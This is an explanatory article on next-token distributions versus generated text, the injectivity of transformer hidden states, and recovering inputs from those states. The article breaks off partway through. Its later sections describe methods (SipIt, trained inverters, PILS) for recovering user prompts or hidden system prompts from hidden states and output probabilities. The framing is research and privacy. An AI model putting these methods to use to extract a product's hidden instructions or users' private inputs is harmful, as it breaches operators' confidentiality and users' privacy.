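# Language models as producers of probability distributions or of tokens

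## What a language model computes and how text is made from it

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers make one by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until it predicts large amounts of existing writing well. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A separate, much simpler procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text.

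The same system therefore fits two descriptions. Under the distribution description, a language model is a function from a text to a probability distribution, a list of probabilities that add up to one. Under the token description, it is a system that takes in text and writes text. Suppose someone asks a model a yes-or-no question, the model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.98, and "yes" appears on the screen. The probability and the written word are different facts about the same run. If the procedure always takes the most probable token, "yes" would also have appeared at a probability of 0.51. If the procedure draws at random from the distribution, something other than "yes" will appear in about two runs out of a hundred, even at 0.98. The difference matters in disputes over whether an outsider can recover a hidden prompt, or whether a model contains a copy of a novel, because evidence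 about probabilities and evidence about written text do not always agree.

### One step of generation

Generation starts with a tokenizer, which cuts the input into tokens. Most models use byte-pair encoding, a method borrowed from file compression. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) illustrate it in *Large Language Models* with the string "abcababc". The most frequent neighbouring pair is "ab", so the method replaces it with a new symbol, "d", which shortens the string to "dcddc". Repeating this over a large collection of English text yields a vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries, in which the most common words are single tokens.

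The network then turns the tokens into a hidden state, a vector of some thousands of numbers that summarises the text so far. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products gives that token's score, its logit, as Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula called softmax converts them into probabilities:

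p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The exponential makes all the scores positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels.

Take a toy vocabulary of four entries: "yes", "no", "indeed" and a marker that ends the text. After some yes-or-no question, the network might produce these numbers:

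| Token | Logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 6 | 0.979 | 0.823 |
| no | 2 | 0.018 | 0.111 |
| indeed | 0 | 0.002 | 0.041 |
| end of text | −1 | 0.001 | 0.025 |

The third column is the next-token distribution. The decoding rule is the procedure that picks a token from it. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "yes". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line one unit long, divided into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability. In the toy example, "yes" covers 0 to 0.979 and "no" covers 0.979 to about 0.997, so a dart landing at 0.42 produces "yes" and one landing at 0.985 produces "no".

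The other common settings change the probabilities before a token is sampled. Temperature is a fixed number that divides every logit before softmax. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it, as the last column of the table shows. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p, so the number of tokens kept varies from step to step.

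Systems often combine these settings, and their order can affect which words remain possible. In the toy example, a top-p of 0.9 keeps only "yes" at temperature 1. Applying a temperature of 2 first lowers the probability of "yes" below 0.9, so top-p also keeps "no", with a rescaled probability of about 0.12. The usual order is temperature, top-k, top-p. According to *DoubtLess* (2026), the makers of the Qwen3 models recommend a temperature of 0.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95 for reasoning. In the toy example, those values would leave "yes" as the only possible first word, although the network gave "no" a probability of 0.018.

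The chosen token is added to the end of the text, and the cycle repeats until the rule selects the end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

### From single tokens to whole texts

Multiplying next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text. This is the chain rule of probability. For a prompt x and a continuation of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, it reads:

p(w₁, …, wₙ | x) = p(w₁ | x) × p(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

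The bar means "given". Suppose the toy network gives the end marker 0.60 and "indeed" 0.30 after "yes", and gives the end marker 0.90 after "yes indeed". The three-token text of "yes", "indeed" and the end marker then has a probability of 0.979 × 0.30 × 0.90, or about 0.26. The text of "yes" and the end marker has a probability of 0.979 × 0.60, or about 0.59. Calculating this for every possible text gives the string distribution.

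That last step assumes that a collection of next-token distributions adds up to a distribution over finite texts. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) raises the question of whether this is always true. It would be false if, for example, a network gave the end marker a probability of zero at every step after "yes". No text beginning with "yes" would ever finish, and the probabilities of all finished texts would sum to less than one. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) treats this as a pathological case and cites a proof that common kinds of model avoid it.

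Sampling one token at a time from the unaltered distributions produces each text at a frequency equal to its string probability. Any other decoding rule produces different frequencies. Greedy decoding always produces "yes" and then stops. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature 1, only "yes" remains at the first step. The second step leaves the end marker and "indeed", with the end marker twice as likely, and the third leaves only the end marker. The text "yes indeed" therefore appears a third of the time instead of about a quarter, and no text beginning with "no" can appear.

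The probabilities of the texts that a system writes depend on both the network and the loop that runs it repeatedly to produce text. In a 2026 blog post, *What does a language model model?*, Vaishnavh Nagarajan recalls realising that the network defines only the next-token distribution, while the loop defines the probabilities of longer sequences, so a different loop would give different ones. People who check models formally also have to account for this. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a tool for computing bounds on the probability that a model's output satisfies a requirement, and treats the decoding settings as part of what the tool analyses.

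### Two functions, and several meanings of "language model"

Let f be the function from a text to a next-token distribution, and let g be the decoding rule, which takes that distribution and returns a token. One step of generation turns a text x into x followed by g(f(x)). If g draws at random, it also needs a random number r, and the token is g(f(x), r). Writing r as an explicit input makes sampling a deterministic function, a device that Simmons (2025) uses in *Heads or Tails*.

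For most settings, the rule g first reshapes the distribution and then draws a token from the result. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) fits greedy decoding, which seems to skip the draw, into the same scheme by treating it as a distribution that puts all its probability on one token. On that reading, everything before the draw can be described in terms of distributions.

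Papers differ on which of these objects they call a language model. Dennis Gross, for example, has published three definitions in about fourteen months. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) defines a language model as a function from a string to a distribution over the next token, which is f alone. This definition suits the paper's method, which follows the most likely continuations of a text as branches of a tree and computes the probability of reaching, for example, a biased sentence. A month later, *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), by the same three people, defined a language model as a function from a string to a string, which they made deterministic by fixing the random seeds. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) defines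 it as a function from a prompt to a distribution over whole strings, from which each call draws one.

None of the three is a mistake, but a statement can be true of one and false of another. "Language models are deterministic" is true of the first, because f returns the same distribution for the same text, apart from small rounding differences between computers. It is true of the second only because the experimenters fixed the seeds. It is false of the third if it means that the same prompt always produces the same string.

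*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* observes that most technical papers implicitly use "language model" to mean a collection of next-token distributions. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) uses the older definition, a probability distribution over complete strings. Simmons defines a language model as the distribution paired with a sampling function, and notes that the term has blurred in recent years. Wagner and Abend describe a gradual shift from wanting models to estimate how likely strings are to wanting a good response to a query. They also write a model that gives such responses as a decision function applied to a learned distribution, which is g after f in different notation.

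### The case for distributions

The simplest argument for the distribution description is that the network never produces a word. Aboulalaâ warns against saying that a model predicts the next best word, since its output is "a measure, not a point", where a measure is a probability distribution. Choosing a word is a separate decision that needs its own standard for a good choice. Everything the model learned from its training text went into the lengths of the pieces. The random number in g carries no information about language, and the few lines of code that throw the dart aren't specific to language.

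The distribution also contains more information than the text made from it. Someone who can compute f for any text can work out what every decoding rule would write, and how often, but can't recover the probability 0.979 from a single written "yes".

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns from existing text, also scores the network on its probabilities. The training program takes a passage, finds the probability that the network gave to the token that came next, and records a loss equal to minus the logarithm of that probability. In the toy example, the loss would be about 0.02 if the passage continued with "yes" and about 4.02 if it continued with "no". Computing the loss involves no decoding rule, so the loss would be the same whether the finished model was going to run greedily or at temperature 2. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang,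 Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard proof that minimising this loss over whole texts amounts to minimising a measure of mismatch between the distribution of the training texts and that of the model.

Over millions of passages, the losses shape the whole list of probabilities, even though each loss depends only on the probability of the token that occurred. This happens because the probabilities must add up to one, so raising one lowers others. It is harder to say what the resulting probabilities are probabilities of, and the answer depends on the training text and on later training.

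The argument applies to the token-by-token models that dominate current use, but not to all language models. Baptista and colleagues point out that diffusion language models work on entire sequences at once and do not use the left-to-right factorization, so they do not produce one next-token distribution per step.

### The case for tokens

The person who asked the yes-or-no question usually receives none of these numbers, and neither do the programs that act on a model's output. In one of the tasks in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, a model drives a simulated taxi on a grid. It receives the taxi's coordinates and fuel level as text and must reply with a direction, which a parser turns into a single move. The software the experimenters used to run their models gave them no access to next-token probabilities, so they had only the written replies to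 work with.

*Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes standard generation as sampling a token, discarding the distribution and passing only the token on as new input. If the sampled token is "no", the continuation has to follow from "no", however improbable that token was. Later steps can still use the network's internal vectors for earlier positions, which helped determine the discarded distribution, but the new input doesn't include the probabilities of the sampled token or its alternatives.

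Zhuang and colleagues' method, Mixture of Inputs, feeds back a blend of the sampled token and the distribution it came from, instead of the token alone. The more spread out the distribution is, the more weight it gets in the blend. Across four models and four benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science, the method matched or beat ordinary generation in all sixteen pairings, by 1.8 percentage points on average. Feeding back the distribution alone usually lowered scores. For the model QwQ-32B, the average fell from 72.9% to 61.0%. *CoTS* (2026), a later, similar proposal, also keeps the sampled token in the blend.

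These results suggest that passing on a single token is a convention engineers can relax, but that existing models depend on it heavily. In a test reported in *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), experimenters ran the network twice at every fiftieth step of a generation that fed back mixtures, once on the mixture and once on the single most probable token, and found little difference in what it computed. This seems at odds with the loss of twelve points. The test swapped only one token at a time, so perhaps differences too small to notice in one step add up over a long solution.

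Of the stages of training, reinforcement learning best supports describing language models as producers of tokens. This later stage is responsible for much of the models' skill at reasoning. The model writes complete solutions, a checker scores them, and the training program makes the better ones more probable. Only solutions the model wrote in that round receive credit. In the most common form, GRPO, the program compares each sampled solution with others to the same problem and gives every token in a solution the same credit. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that an equals sign then receives as much credit as the decisive step in the argument.

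Even so, the reward changes a set of probabilities. Huang and colleagues show that when answers are simply right or wrong, reinforcement learning implicitly targets the model's own string distribution restricted to right answers. If "yes" and "yes indeed" were the only right answers in the toy example, their probabilities would ideally rise from 0.59 and 0.26 to 0.69 and 0.31, and the probability of every other string would fall to zero. In practice, though, random noise in the training updates makes the target drift and lose variety.

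Some later training scores the model's probability distributions directly. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text and learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns at each position. Many implementations use only the probability of the token that the student wrote. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 judged this too noisy and compared the two models over the full vocabulary instead. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines rewards based on the probability that the model gives to a known correct answer. With these rewards, the model doesn't have to write an answer during training, but it still has to write the reasoning that comes before the answer, which is sampled like any other text.

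## Whether different prompts can give the same output

A function is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that language models have this property in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, but many readers took the title to be obviously false. A blog post of the same name describes thousands of X users posting ChatGPT screenshots to disprove the claim. Counterexamples are easy to make. For example, a chatbot asked to reply yes or no will answer "yes" both to whether Paris is in France and to whether seven is a prime number.

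Under the token description, one pair of prompts with the same answer, like those in the screenshots, is enough to show that a language model isn't injective. Nikolaou and colleagues' claim of injectivity is about an earlier stage, the function from a prompt to the hidden state at its last token, which is the vector used to compute the next-token distribution. In *Injective and Invertible LLMs*, a set of slides on the paper, Mencattini and Nikolaou list vectors, distributions and tokens as three things that could count as a model's output, and say that they analyse the vectors.

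Two prompts can give the same text while producing different distributions and hidden states, which a screenshot of the text doesn't show. Suppose the toy network gives "yes" a probability of 0.979 after one question and 0.974 after another. Greedy decoding writes "yes" both times, but the distributions differ. The hidden states must differ too, since one state can't produce two distributions.

Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and added the words "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to the end of each. The predicted next token was "dog" every time, but in the model Mistral-7B the two closest final hidden states were still about 3.5 apart in straight-line distance. The researchers would have counted two prompts as having the same state, which they call a collision, if the distance were below 0.000001.

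### Why collisions have probability zero

Many parts of a neural network are not injective, meaning that they can give the same output for different inputs. This was a better reason for doubt than the screenshots. ReLU, a function that some networks apply to their internal numbers, turns every negative number into zero, so −5 and −1 both become 0. Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, removes most of the difference between a vector and its double. Attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, takes weighted averages, and different numbers can have the same average.

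If a network were given arbitrary vectors, it would map some different ones to the same point. But in ordinary use it receives sequences of tokens, and a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many of those. The question is whether any two of these prompts map to exactly the same point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

The proof fixes two different prompts, s and t, and varies the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let θ stand for all the parameters together and r(s, θ) for the last hidden state that they produce for prompt s. The squared distance between the two states is

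h(θ) = ‖r(s, θ) − r(t, θ)‖²

and the prompts collide at exactly those values of θ where h(θ) is zero.

The function h is real-analytic, which means that near any point it equals a polynomial with infinitely many terms. Exponentials and ordinary polynomials are real-analytic, and so are the smooth functions that most current models use in place of ReLU. Adding, multiplying or nesting real-analytic functions gives another real-analytic function, as does dividing by one that is never zero. Nikolaou and colleagues show that every part of a transformer, the standard network design for language models, is real-analytic.

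A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. For example, x² − 2 is zero at only two points on a line, and x² + y² − 1 is zero only on a circle, which has no area. A real-analytic function cannot be zero throughout a region and then rise at its edge.

To show that h isn't zero everywhere, the proof needs only one setting of the parameters that separates s from t, even if that setting would be useless for predicting text. If the prompts end in different tokens, the proof sets every layer to zero, so that the last hidden state is the vector for the last token plus a vector for its position, and gives the two tokens different vectors. If the prompts have different lengths, it does the same with the position vectors. If the prompts have the same length and the same last token but differ somewhere earlier, it sets one attention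 head so that the last position takes nearly all its information from the first place where they differ. Since a separating setting exists in every case, the parameter settings at which s and t collide have zero volume.

Different pairs of prompts may need different artificial settings, but there are only finitely many pairs, and combining finitely many sets of zero volume gives a set of zero volume. Developers start training from random parameters, usually drawn from a bell curve or a similar continuous distribution. The chance of drawing a point in a set of zero volume is zero, so a newly initialised network is injective with probability one.

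Training then moves the parameters and could conceivably move them into the collision set. One step of gradient descent, the basic training method, replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is a step size between 0 and 1. The argument would fail if a step flattened a whole region of parameter space onto the collision set. This would require the determinant of the step's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, to be zero throughout the region, because the determinant gives the factor by which the step scales a small volume.

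The determinant is also real-analytic, so finding one point where it isn't zero is enough to show that it is nonzero almost everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues use the point where every parameter is zero. The eigenvalues they calculate there give a determinant of (1 − η²‖w‖²)^d, where η is the step size, d is the length of the hidden state, and w is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the training example's target distribution. The length of w is always below 1, so the determinant is positive for any step size below 1. A training step therefore bends and stretches the parameter space without flattening it, almost everywhere. If the parameters had zero probability of lying in the collision set before the step, they still have zero probability afterwards. This holds for any finite number of steps and any choice of training text.

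Someone can deliberately build a network with collisions by giving two tokens the same vector. Two prompts that differ only in using one token in place of the other would then give the same output. According to the theorem, random initialisation followed by gradient descent has probability zero of producing a network with collisions.

### From states to distributions and tokens

Different hidden states may give the same next-token distribution. Networks commonly normalise the last state once more before calculating logits, and softmax cancels any constant added to all the logits. Either operation could remove the difference between two states.

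Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, deal with this in an appendix. They wanted to work out a hidden instruction from data that a model had written while following it, and needed to know that no other instruction would fit the model's probabilities equally well. They apply the same proof to the function

f(s, θ) = softmax(U · LN(r(s, θ)))

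where LN is the last normalisation and U is the matrix that holds one vector per vocabulary token. All of this is real-analytic, so the only new requirement is an artificial setting in which the two distributions differ. Hu and colleagues start from the earlier setting and choose the token vectors so that the normalised states, a and b, remain different. They then set the first row of U to a, the second row to b and all other rows to zero. For prompt s, the first token's logit is a · a and the second's is a · b. If a and b are equally long, a · a is the larger, so s makes the first token the most probable and t makes the second token the most probable. The part of the proof about training applies as it stands.

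If a language model is described as producing distributions, the disputed title is true, at least for an idealised network that calculates with exact numbers. With probability one, two different prompts give different next-token distributions. Their string distributions also differ, provided every text eventually ends, because the probability of a next token such as "yes" is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that begin with it.

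Different prompts can give the same next token, because there are far more prompts than tokens. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. That allows about 2.5 billion prompts of two tokens, but only 50,257 possible next tokens. Under greedy decoding or any other deterministic rule, at least one token must therefore follow 50,257 or more of those prompts. A token sampled from the unaltered distribution is even less informative about the prompt. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so seeing a token never completely rules out any prompt.

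The screenshots show pairs of different prompts that got the same whole written answer. Counting alone can't prove that such pairs exist, since a model can write at least as many different long texts as there are prompts.

### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in existing models. They drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text and a collection of Python code, and compared the last hidden states of every pair, about five billion pairs. They repeated this for models from the GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama families, among others, and at several depths in each network. No pair came within the collision threshold of 0.000001. The smallest distance in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62. The closest pairs in that model and in Mistral-7B were mostly pieces of Python code that were identical except for a few blank lines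 at the end.

They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, and compared every pair of continuations of the same prompt. For Gemma3-1B this meant more than 343 billion pairs, again with no collisions.

These numbers are small beside the number of possible prompts. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, which allows about 2^31,983 pairs of full-length prompts, while 343 billion is about 2^38. The blog post on the paper calls the search a "sanity check" and notes that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The choice of pairs is also a weakness, because the two prompts in each pair of the larger test differ only in their last token, where the network computes the last hidden state. Prompts that differ in a single word hundreds of tokens earlier would probably be harder to separate, and that test contains none. The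 prompts ending in "the lazy" are closer to this case, because they share their last tokens and the difference has to reach the last hidden state from earlier in the prompt.

Longer prompts seem to bring some pairs closer together by one measure, the distance between two states divided by the number of token positions at which the prompts differ. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found that this ratio fell as prompts got longer for the hardest pairs in Llama 3 and Qwen models. Nikolaou and colleagues had found that the smallest distance between states in GPT-2 Small rose with prompt length and then levelled off. The two results are compatible because longer prompts usually differ in more places, so the ratio shrinks even if the distance stays steady.

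One reply to the objection about numbers is that the case for injectivity rests on the proof, which covers all pairs at once, rather than on the search. However, the proof assumes exact real numbers and plain gradient descent. Von Strauss extends it to other smooth training methods, including the popular optimiser Adam, but notes that it still doesn't cover common practices such as capping the size of the gradient to keep training stable and carrying out updates in low-precision arithmetic. Whether injectivity survives these practices is an open problem, according to von Strauss. For the large models that people use, the theorem is therefore a strong reason to expect no collisions among ordinary prompts, and the search is a useful check that the idealisation isn't badly wrong.

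### Recovering a prompt from its hidden states

"Hence invertible" in the paper's title means that only one prompt can produce each hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues used this to build SipIt, an algorithm that recovers the prompt from hidden states. It requires the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in the prompt, not just the last.

In the usual kind of language model, the hidden state at a position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. SipIt therefore works from left to right. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "a b". SipIt runs the network on each of the three tokens and compares the results with the first observed state. Only "a" matches. It then runs "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" matches the second observed state. For a prompt of 20 tokens in GPT-2, this takes at most 20 × 50,257 tests, or about a million. SipIt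 usually needs far fewer, because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran SipIt on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them meaningful sentences and 10 random tokens. SipIt recovered every token of every prompt, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered everything but took about 65 minutes per prompt. HardPrompts, an existing method that also uses gradients, recovered nothing. That comparison is a little unfair because its inventors designed HardPrompts to find effective prompts for models that connect text with images, and Nikolaou and colleagues had to adapt it.

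SipIt also made no errors on 100-token prompts in GPT-2, or on 10-token prompts in versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. In the rounded models, it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. It recovered random tokens faster than real sentences. The paper also proves that SipIt recovers the prompt correctly from altered states if the alteration at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

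Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search method, also on GPT-2 Small and with the states at every position. Their method adjusts a vector, which needn't correspond to any token, until the network's state comes close to the observed one. It then looks up the nearest real tokens and tests them in order, whereas SipIt keeps returning to real tokens during its search.

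With 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidate tokens, the method recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute most of the improvement to the longer candidate list, though the extra steps also helped, since 2,000 steps with the shorter list recovered about 84%. SipIt recovered all 100 prompts in a shared test set and was at least 27 times faster.

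The errors came from the search method, not from collisions. Most were near misses, in which the correct token was close to the top of the candidate list but the method chose a neighbour. They were concentrated on the most common tokens in English, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. The vectors for these tokens lie close together, so a small error in the search can select the wrong one. Names, digits and technical terms lie further apart and were much easier to recover. If two tokens had collided, the wrong one would have matched the observed state perfectly. Instead, the network's state no longer matched after a wrong choice, and by the end of the prompt the total mismatch was about ten billion times as large as after a correct recovery.

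This matters for privacy because some systems run the first layers of a model on a user's device and send only the hidden states to a server, on the assumption that nobody can read them. Słowikowski and Majewski recommend treating last-layer states as no less sensitive than the original text, and Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data-protection rules for prompts should also apply to stored states.

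Recovering prompts with SipIt gives only limited evidence for the theorem. Each step shows that the right token matched the state at its own position and that the tokens tried before it did not. SipIt doesn't test the theorem's main claim, that the last state alone identifies the whole prompt. Checking every 20-token prompt against the last state alone would take up to 2^312 trials, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave the search for a practical method to future work. The evidence for the main claim is their proof and the distances they measured.

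### What rounding changes

The injectivity theorem assumes exact real numbers, but an actual hidden state is a list of rounded numbers, so only finitely many states are possible. A result that holds with probability one for real numbers may not hold for rounded ones. For example, a real number chosen at random is irrational with probability one, but every ordinary number that a computer stores is rational.

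GPT-2 Small has 50,257^1,024 possible prompts of the full 1,024 tokens, or about 2^15,992. Its final hidden state, which determines the output, has 768 entries. At 16 bits per entry, the hidden state can take at most 2^12,288 values, so some of these prompts must give the same output. At 32 bits, the limit is 2^24,576 values, which is more than the number of prompts, so counting alone doesn't show whether any two give the same output.

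| Object in GPT-2 Small | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Next token | about 2^15.6 |
| Last hidden state at 16 bits | at most 2^12,288 |
| Prompt of 1,024 tokens | about 2^15,992 |
| Last hidden state at 32 bits | at most 2^24,576 |
| States at all 1,024 positions at 16 bits | at most 2^12,582,912 |

At 16 bits there are more prompts than states, so some prompts must share a state, and at least one state must be shared by 2^3,704 or more prompts. Prompts that share a state have identical next-token distributions. At 32 bits there are more states than prompts, so counting them doesn't show whether any prompts share a state.

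Some sufficiently long prompts must share a last state, because each additional token adds information to the prompt while the last state stays the same size. In GPT-2, each token adds about 15.6 bits, so at 16 bits per entry, collisions become unavoidable at 787 tokens. Newer models have larger states but accept much longer prompts. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries in its hidden state and accepts about 131,000 tokens, so even at 32 bits per entry, some prompts of around 7,700 tokens must collide. The statement that no two prompts share a last state is therefore false, taken literally, for that model as it runs on a computer.

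This limit does not apply to SipIt because it receives a new state for every token. At each step it has to distinguish only 50,257 possibilities, and a state stored in 16-bit numbers can take up to 2^12,288 values.

The count also doesn't identify which prompts collide. Nearly all of the 2^15,992 prompts are meaningless strings of tokens, and the prompts people actually write could still all have distinct states. In experiments with coarser rounding, Von Strauss found no collisions among sampled prompts when rounding the network's internal values to 8 bits, and a small number at 4 bits, mainly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights instead. That gives a slightly different network whose states can still be precise, whereas rounding the internal values removes detail from the states themselves.

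### Preserved, readable and used

Nikolaou and colleagues describe the hidden state as "lossless", which does not by itself mean that the prompt is easy to read from it. A good encryption scheme is also lossless, because every message has its own encrypted form, but someone without the key can't read any of the messages.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of "invertible". Transformers aren't invertible if the inputs can be any vectors, for the same reasons that ReLU and normalisation aren't injective, but all language models are invertible if the inputs are a finite collection of texts. The paper adopts a practical meaning, in which a model is invertible if someone can find a function that recovers the input. By that standard, GPT-2 Small is invertible from its full set of hidden states, on the prompts that people have tried. Nobody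 has shown the same for its last state alone. Recovering the input from probabilities or written text is harder still, and researchers have mostly attempted it by training a separate network.

The difference matters to people who study the inside of models with probes, small programs trained to read a particular fact from a hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues say that if a probe fails, the cause isn't missing information. That is correct in their idealised setting, but it explains little, because injectivity would hold even if changing a word in the prompt altered only the twentieth decimal place of the state. No probe could find a change that small, and no later part of the network would respond to it.

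The model may keep this information without using it. Mencattini and Nikolaou contrast their result with the information theorist Naftali Tishby's theory that networks learn partly by compressing their inputs, and conclude that an injective model does no compression. This follows if compressing two inputs means giving them identical representations. But a network could also discard a distinction in practice by giving two inputs representations so similar that it treats them alike from then on.

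Measurements don't generally show the distances between different prompts' vectors shrinking as they pass through the network. Nikolaou and colleagues found that these distances tend to grow from layer to layer, which they interpreted as deeper layers sharpening the distinctions. Von Strauss found the same growth but traced it to the vectors getting longer. When corrected for length, the separation stayed roughly constant through the network. Distance shows only that the vectors differ, and some differences have little effect on what comes next.

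Each of the 10,000 Wikipedia passages placed before "the lazy" clearly changed the last hidden state, but the model still predicted "dog" every time. The passages may have changed the probability of "dog". If it was 0.98 after one passage and 0.97 after another, anyone who could see the distributions would notice immediately, but someone who could see only sampled words would need roughly two thousand runs of each prompt to be reasonably sure of the difference.

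## Recovering a hidden prompt from probabilities and from text

Many products that run on language models start every conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that users can't see. Prompt inversion means working out a hidden prompt from the model's output. In principle, one next-token distribution is enough, because the injectivity theorem implies that no other prompt gives exactly the same distribution. Text alone gives less information about the prompt, since different prompts can lead to the same reply, and how much less depends on how much text there is.

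Meta's open Llama 2 models, released in 2023, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so one output token carries at most 15 bits of information, while a 64-token prompt can hold about 960. A probability distribution over the next token can carry far more than one token. In the smallest Llama 2 model, it is computed from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, which occupy 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A long reply can also carry enough information to identify the prompt, but much of its wording would be the same for many other prompts, and some of it comes from random sampling.

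### One distribution

*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) was the first attempt to recover prompts directly from next-token probabilities. The researchers trained a second network, an inverter, to take in a distribution and write the prompt behind it. The inverter was a 222-million-parameter version of T5, a text-to-text model from Google. T5 takes a sequence of vectors, one per token, so the researchers took the logarithms of the 32,000 probabilities and split the list into 42 pieces, which T5 processed like a text of 42 tokens. They trained the inverter on 2.33 million prompts, mostly short questions and instructions.

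The inverter exactly recovered 23.4% of new prompts from the same collection, each from a single distribution of Llama 2 Chat. A second inverter, which received text sampled from the model instead, recovered none exactly, but it often got the topic and much of the wording right. It scored 65.1 on token F1, which measures how far two texts use the same tokens on a scale from 0 to 100, while the first inverter scored 75.8.

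The inverter that used probabilities also made many errors, usually in the details. It recovered "What are the benefits of practicing mindfulness meditation?" exactly, but turned a question about John Steinbeck and *Of Mice and Men* into one about J.D. Salinger and *The Catcher in the Rye*. In a test on prompts with personal details, it got the country right in 76% to 84% of cases and the surname in less than 2%. Exact recovery fell to 8.2% on a set of coding prompts and 6.6% on a set of conversational prompts, both unlike most of the training prompts.

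These rates are lower limits on how much a distribution reveals, because they also depend on how good the inverter is. In smaller experiments on GPT-2, Morris and colleagues got clearly better results with larger inverters, but the size of the GPT-2 model made almost no difference.

### Traces in the improbable tokens

A model uses the next-token distribution only to choose the next token, so it is not obvious why the distribution should still depend on the exact word used many tokens earlier. Morris and colleagues tested this dependence by replacing one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia paragraphs with a close synonym and running Llama 2 on both versions. They then compared the two next-token distributions at different distances from the replaced word.

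They used two measures. The first was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. Each term is multiplied by p(v), so probable tokens dominate the sum. The second measure was the number of bits that differed between the two lists when every probability was stored as a 16-bit number. It gives improbable tokens as much weight as probable ones.

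The divergence faded towards zero as the distance from the synonym grew, but many of the bits still differed. By then the early word barely affected which token was likely to come next, though it still shifted the probabilities of thousands of unlikely tokens. If one of these tokens goes from a probability of one in a million to two in a million, the doubling is easy to see in the list of numbers but adds less than a millionth of a nat to the divergence. Someone sampling tokens would see this one only once in every half a million to a million draws.

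Another experiment showed that an inverter can use these traces. The 1,000 most probable tokens held 98% of the probability on average, but an inverter trained and tested on those tokens alone scored 45% lower on BLEU, a measure of overlapping phrases, than one that had the whole distribution. With only the top 100 tokens, it recovered very little. Sampling mostly produces tokens from the top of the list, so it leaves out much of the information the inverter uses.

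### A sequence of distributions

The distributions at later steps of a reply also depend on the prompt, but each one contains tens of thousands of numbers. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) makes using them all more practical with a method called PILS, which compresses each distribution to about the size of the hidden state without losing information.

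The compression works because every logit z(v) is the product w(v) · h of a token's vector and the same hidden state h. Subtracting the log-probability of a reference token r cancels the sum that softmax divides by:

ln p(v) − ln p(r) = z(v) − z(r) = (w(v) − w(r)) · h

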